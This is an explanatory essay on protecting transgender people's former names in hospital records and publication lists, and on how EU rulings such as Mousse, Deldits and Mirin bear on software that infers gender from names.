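Doctors need to know about Nadia's penicillin allergy, and they can see it without knowing that an earlier file called her Tobias. If the hospital moves all her results under one patient number and shows her current name, staff will mainly need the restricted history of her names when something arrives from outside, such as an X-ray labelled Tobias Brandt. A records clerk with access can match it to her. If all staff could search by old name, any of them who had known Nadia before her transition could find her current record.

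In an emergency, waiting for the clerk could kill Nadia if her doctors miss an allergy. A hospital can let any doctor open the restricted names after giving a reason, and review the log afterwards. This protects her privacy less than a strict limit would, since the review happens only after somebody has read the name.

Old letters and scans often have the name in the image itself. The hospital can keep the originals under restricted access, as evidence of what doctors wrote at the time, and show staff relabelled copies. Relabelling takes work and could introduce mistakes, such as attaching a scan to the wrong patient.

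A name is a poor guide to clinical care. If a laboratory inferred Nadia's sex from her name, it might compare her blood tests with the wrong normal range. Staff should record the facts the test depends on, such as hormone treatment, and restrict access to them as they would for other medical details.

### Work that only some readers should connect

Mara may want a hiring committee to see all 20 of her papers while students who search for her find only the recent ones. ACM lets authors separate, link or replace their names, but each option applies to every reader. A profile could let her choose which papers are public and give the committee a private link to the full list.

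This works well if publishers have replaced the old name on those papers. If they have not, the committee will see "Martin Feldkamp" as soon as it opens one of them. Hiding the name on the list doesn't help, because anyone can search for a title. The software can keep the connection between the two names from the public, but it cannot stop a committee member from passing it on.

A university library could instead confirm to the committee how many papers Mara has written and how often others have cited them, without naming the papers. The committee would have to trust the library and would learn nothing about the papers' quality. Most hiring decisions require more information than that, so in practice Mara has to choose whom to tell.

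### What EU law leaves open on inferred gender

None of these rulings concerned software that guesses gender from a name. *Mousse* comes closest, and a company could try to use it to justify such software. The CJEU thought names were enough to personalise messages, so a railway might stop asking for titles, keep the names and have a program choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" from them.

The Court's reasoning seems to count against inferring a customer's title. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which would include an inferred label on a customer's file. The label therefore needs a legal ground, and a company can still easily use a neutral greeting instead. The Court also considered what customers reasonably expect. If they don't expect a railway to process a title they typed in, they have even less reason to expect it to process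 one that a program guessed. No ruling settles the point, though, and the judgment concerned commercial messages, so it offers little guidance on researchers who infer gender to estimate totals and never contact anyone.

*Deldits* suggests that people could have a wrongly inferred gender label corrected. That case was about a public register, but the GDPR's right to correction applies to any organisation that controls personal data. But people rarely know that such a label exists.

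A company could also answer as the Kúria did, by defining its field so that the entry is accurate. It might say that the field records the gender most people associate with the customer's first name, so "male" is correct for Marcus. That defence is reasonable for a study of how readers perceive names. It fails if the company uses the field to decide how to address Marcus Hale, because the company is then treating the label as a fact about her.

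In *Mirin*, the CJEU held that refusing to recognise a change of gender can hinder free movement "whether or not that change is linked to a change of first name". The ruling binds governments and does not directly apply to a company's guesses about gender. But it means EU law already allows for someone like Marcus, whose gender on paper may change while her name stays the same. A program that works from the name alone would not detect that change.
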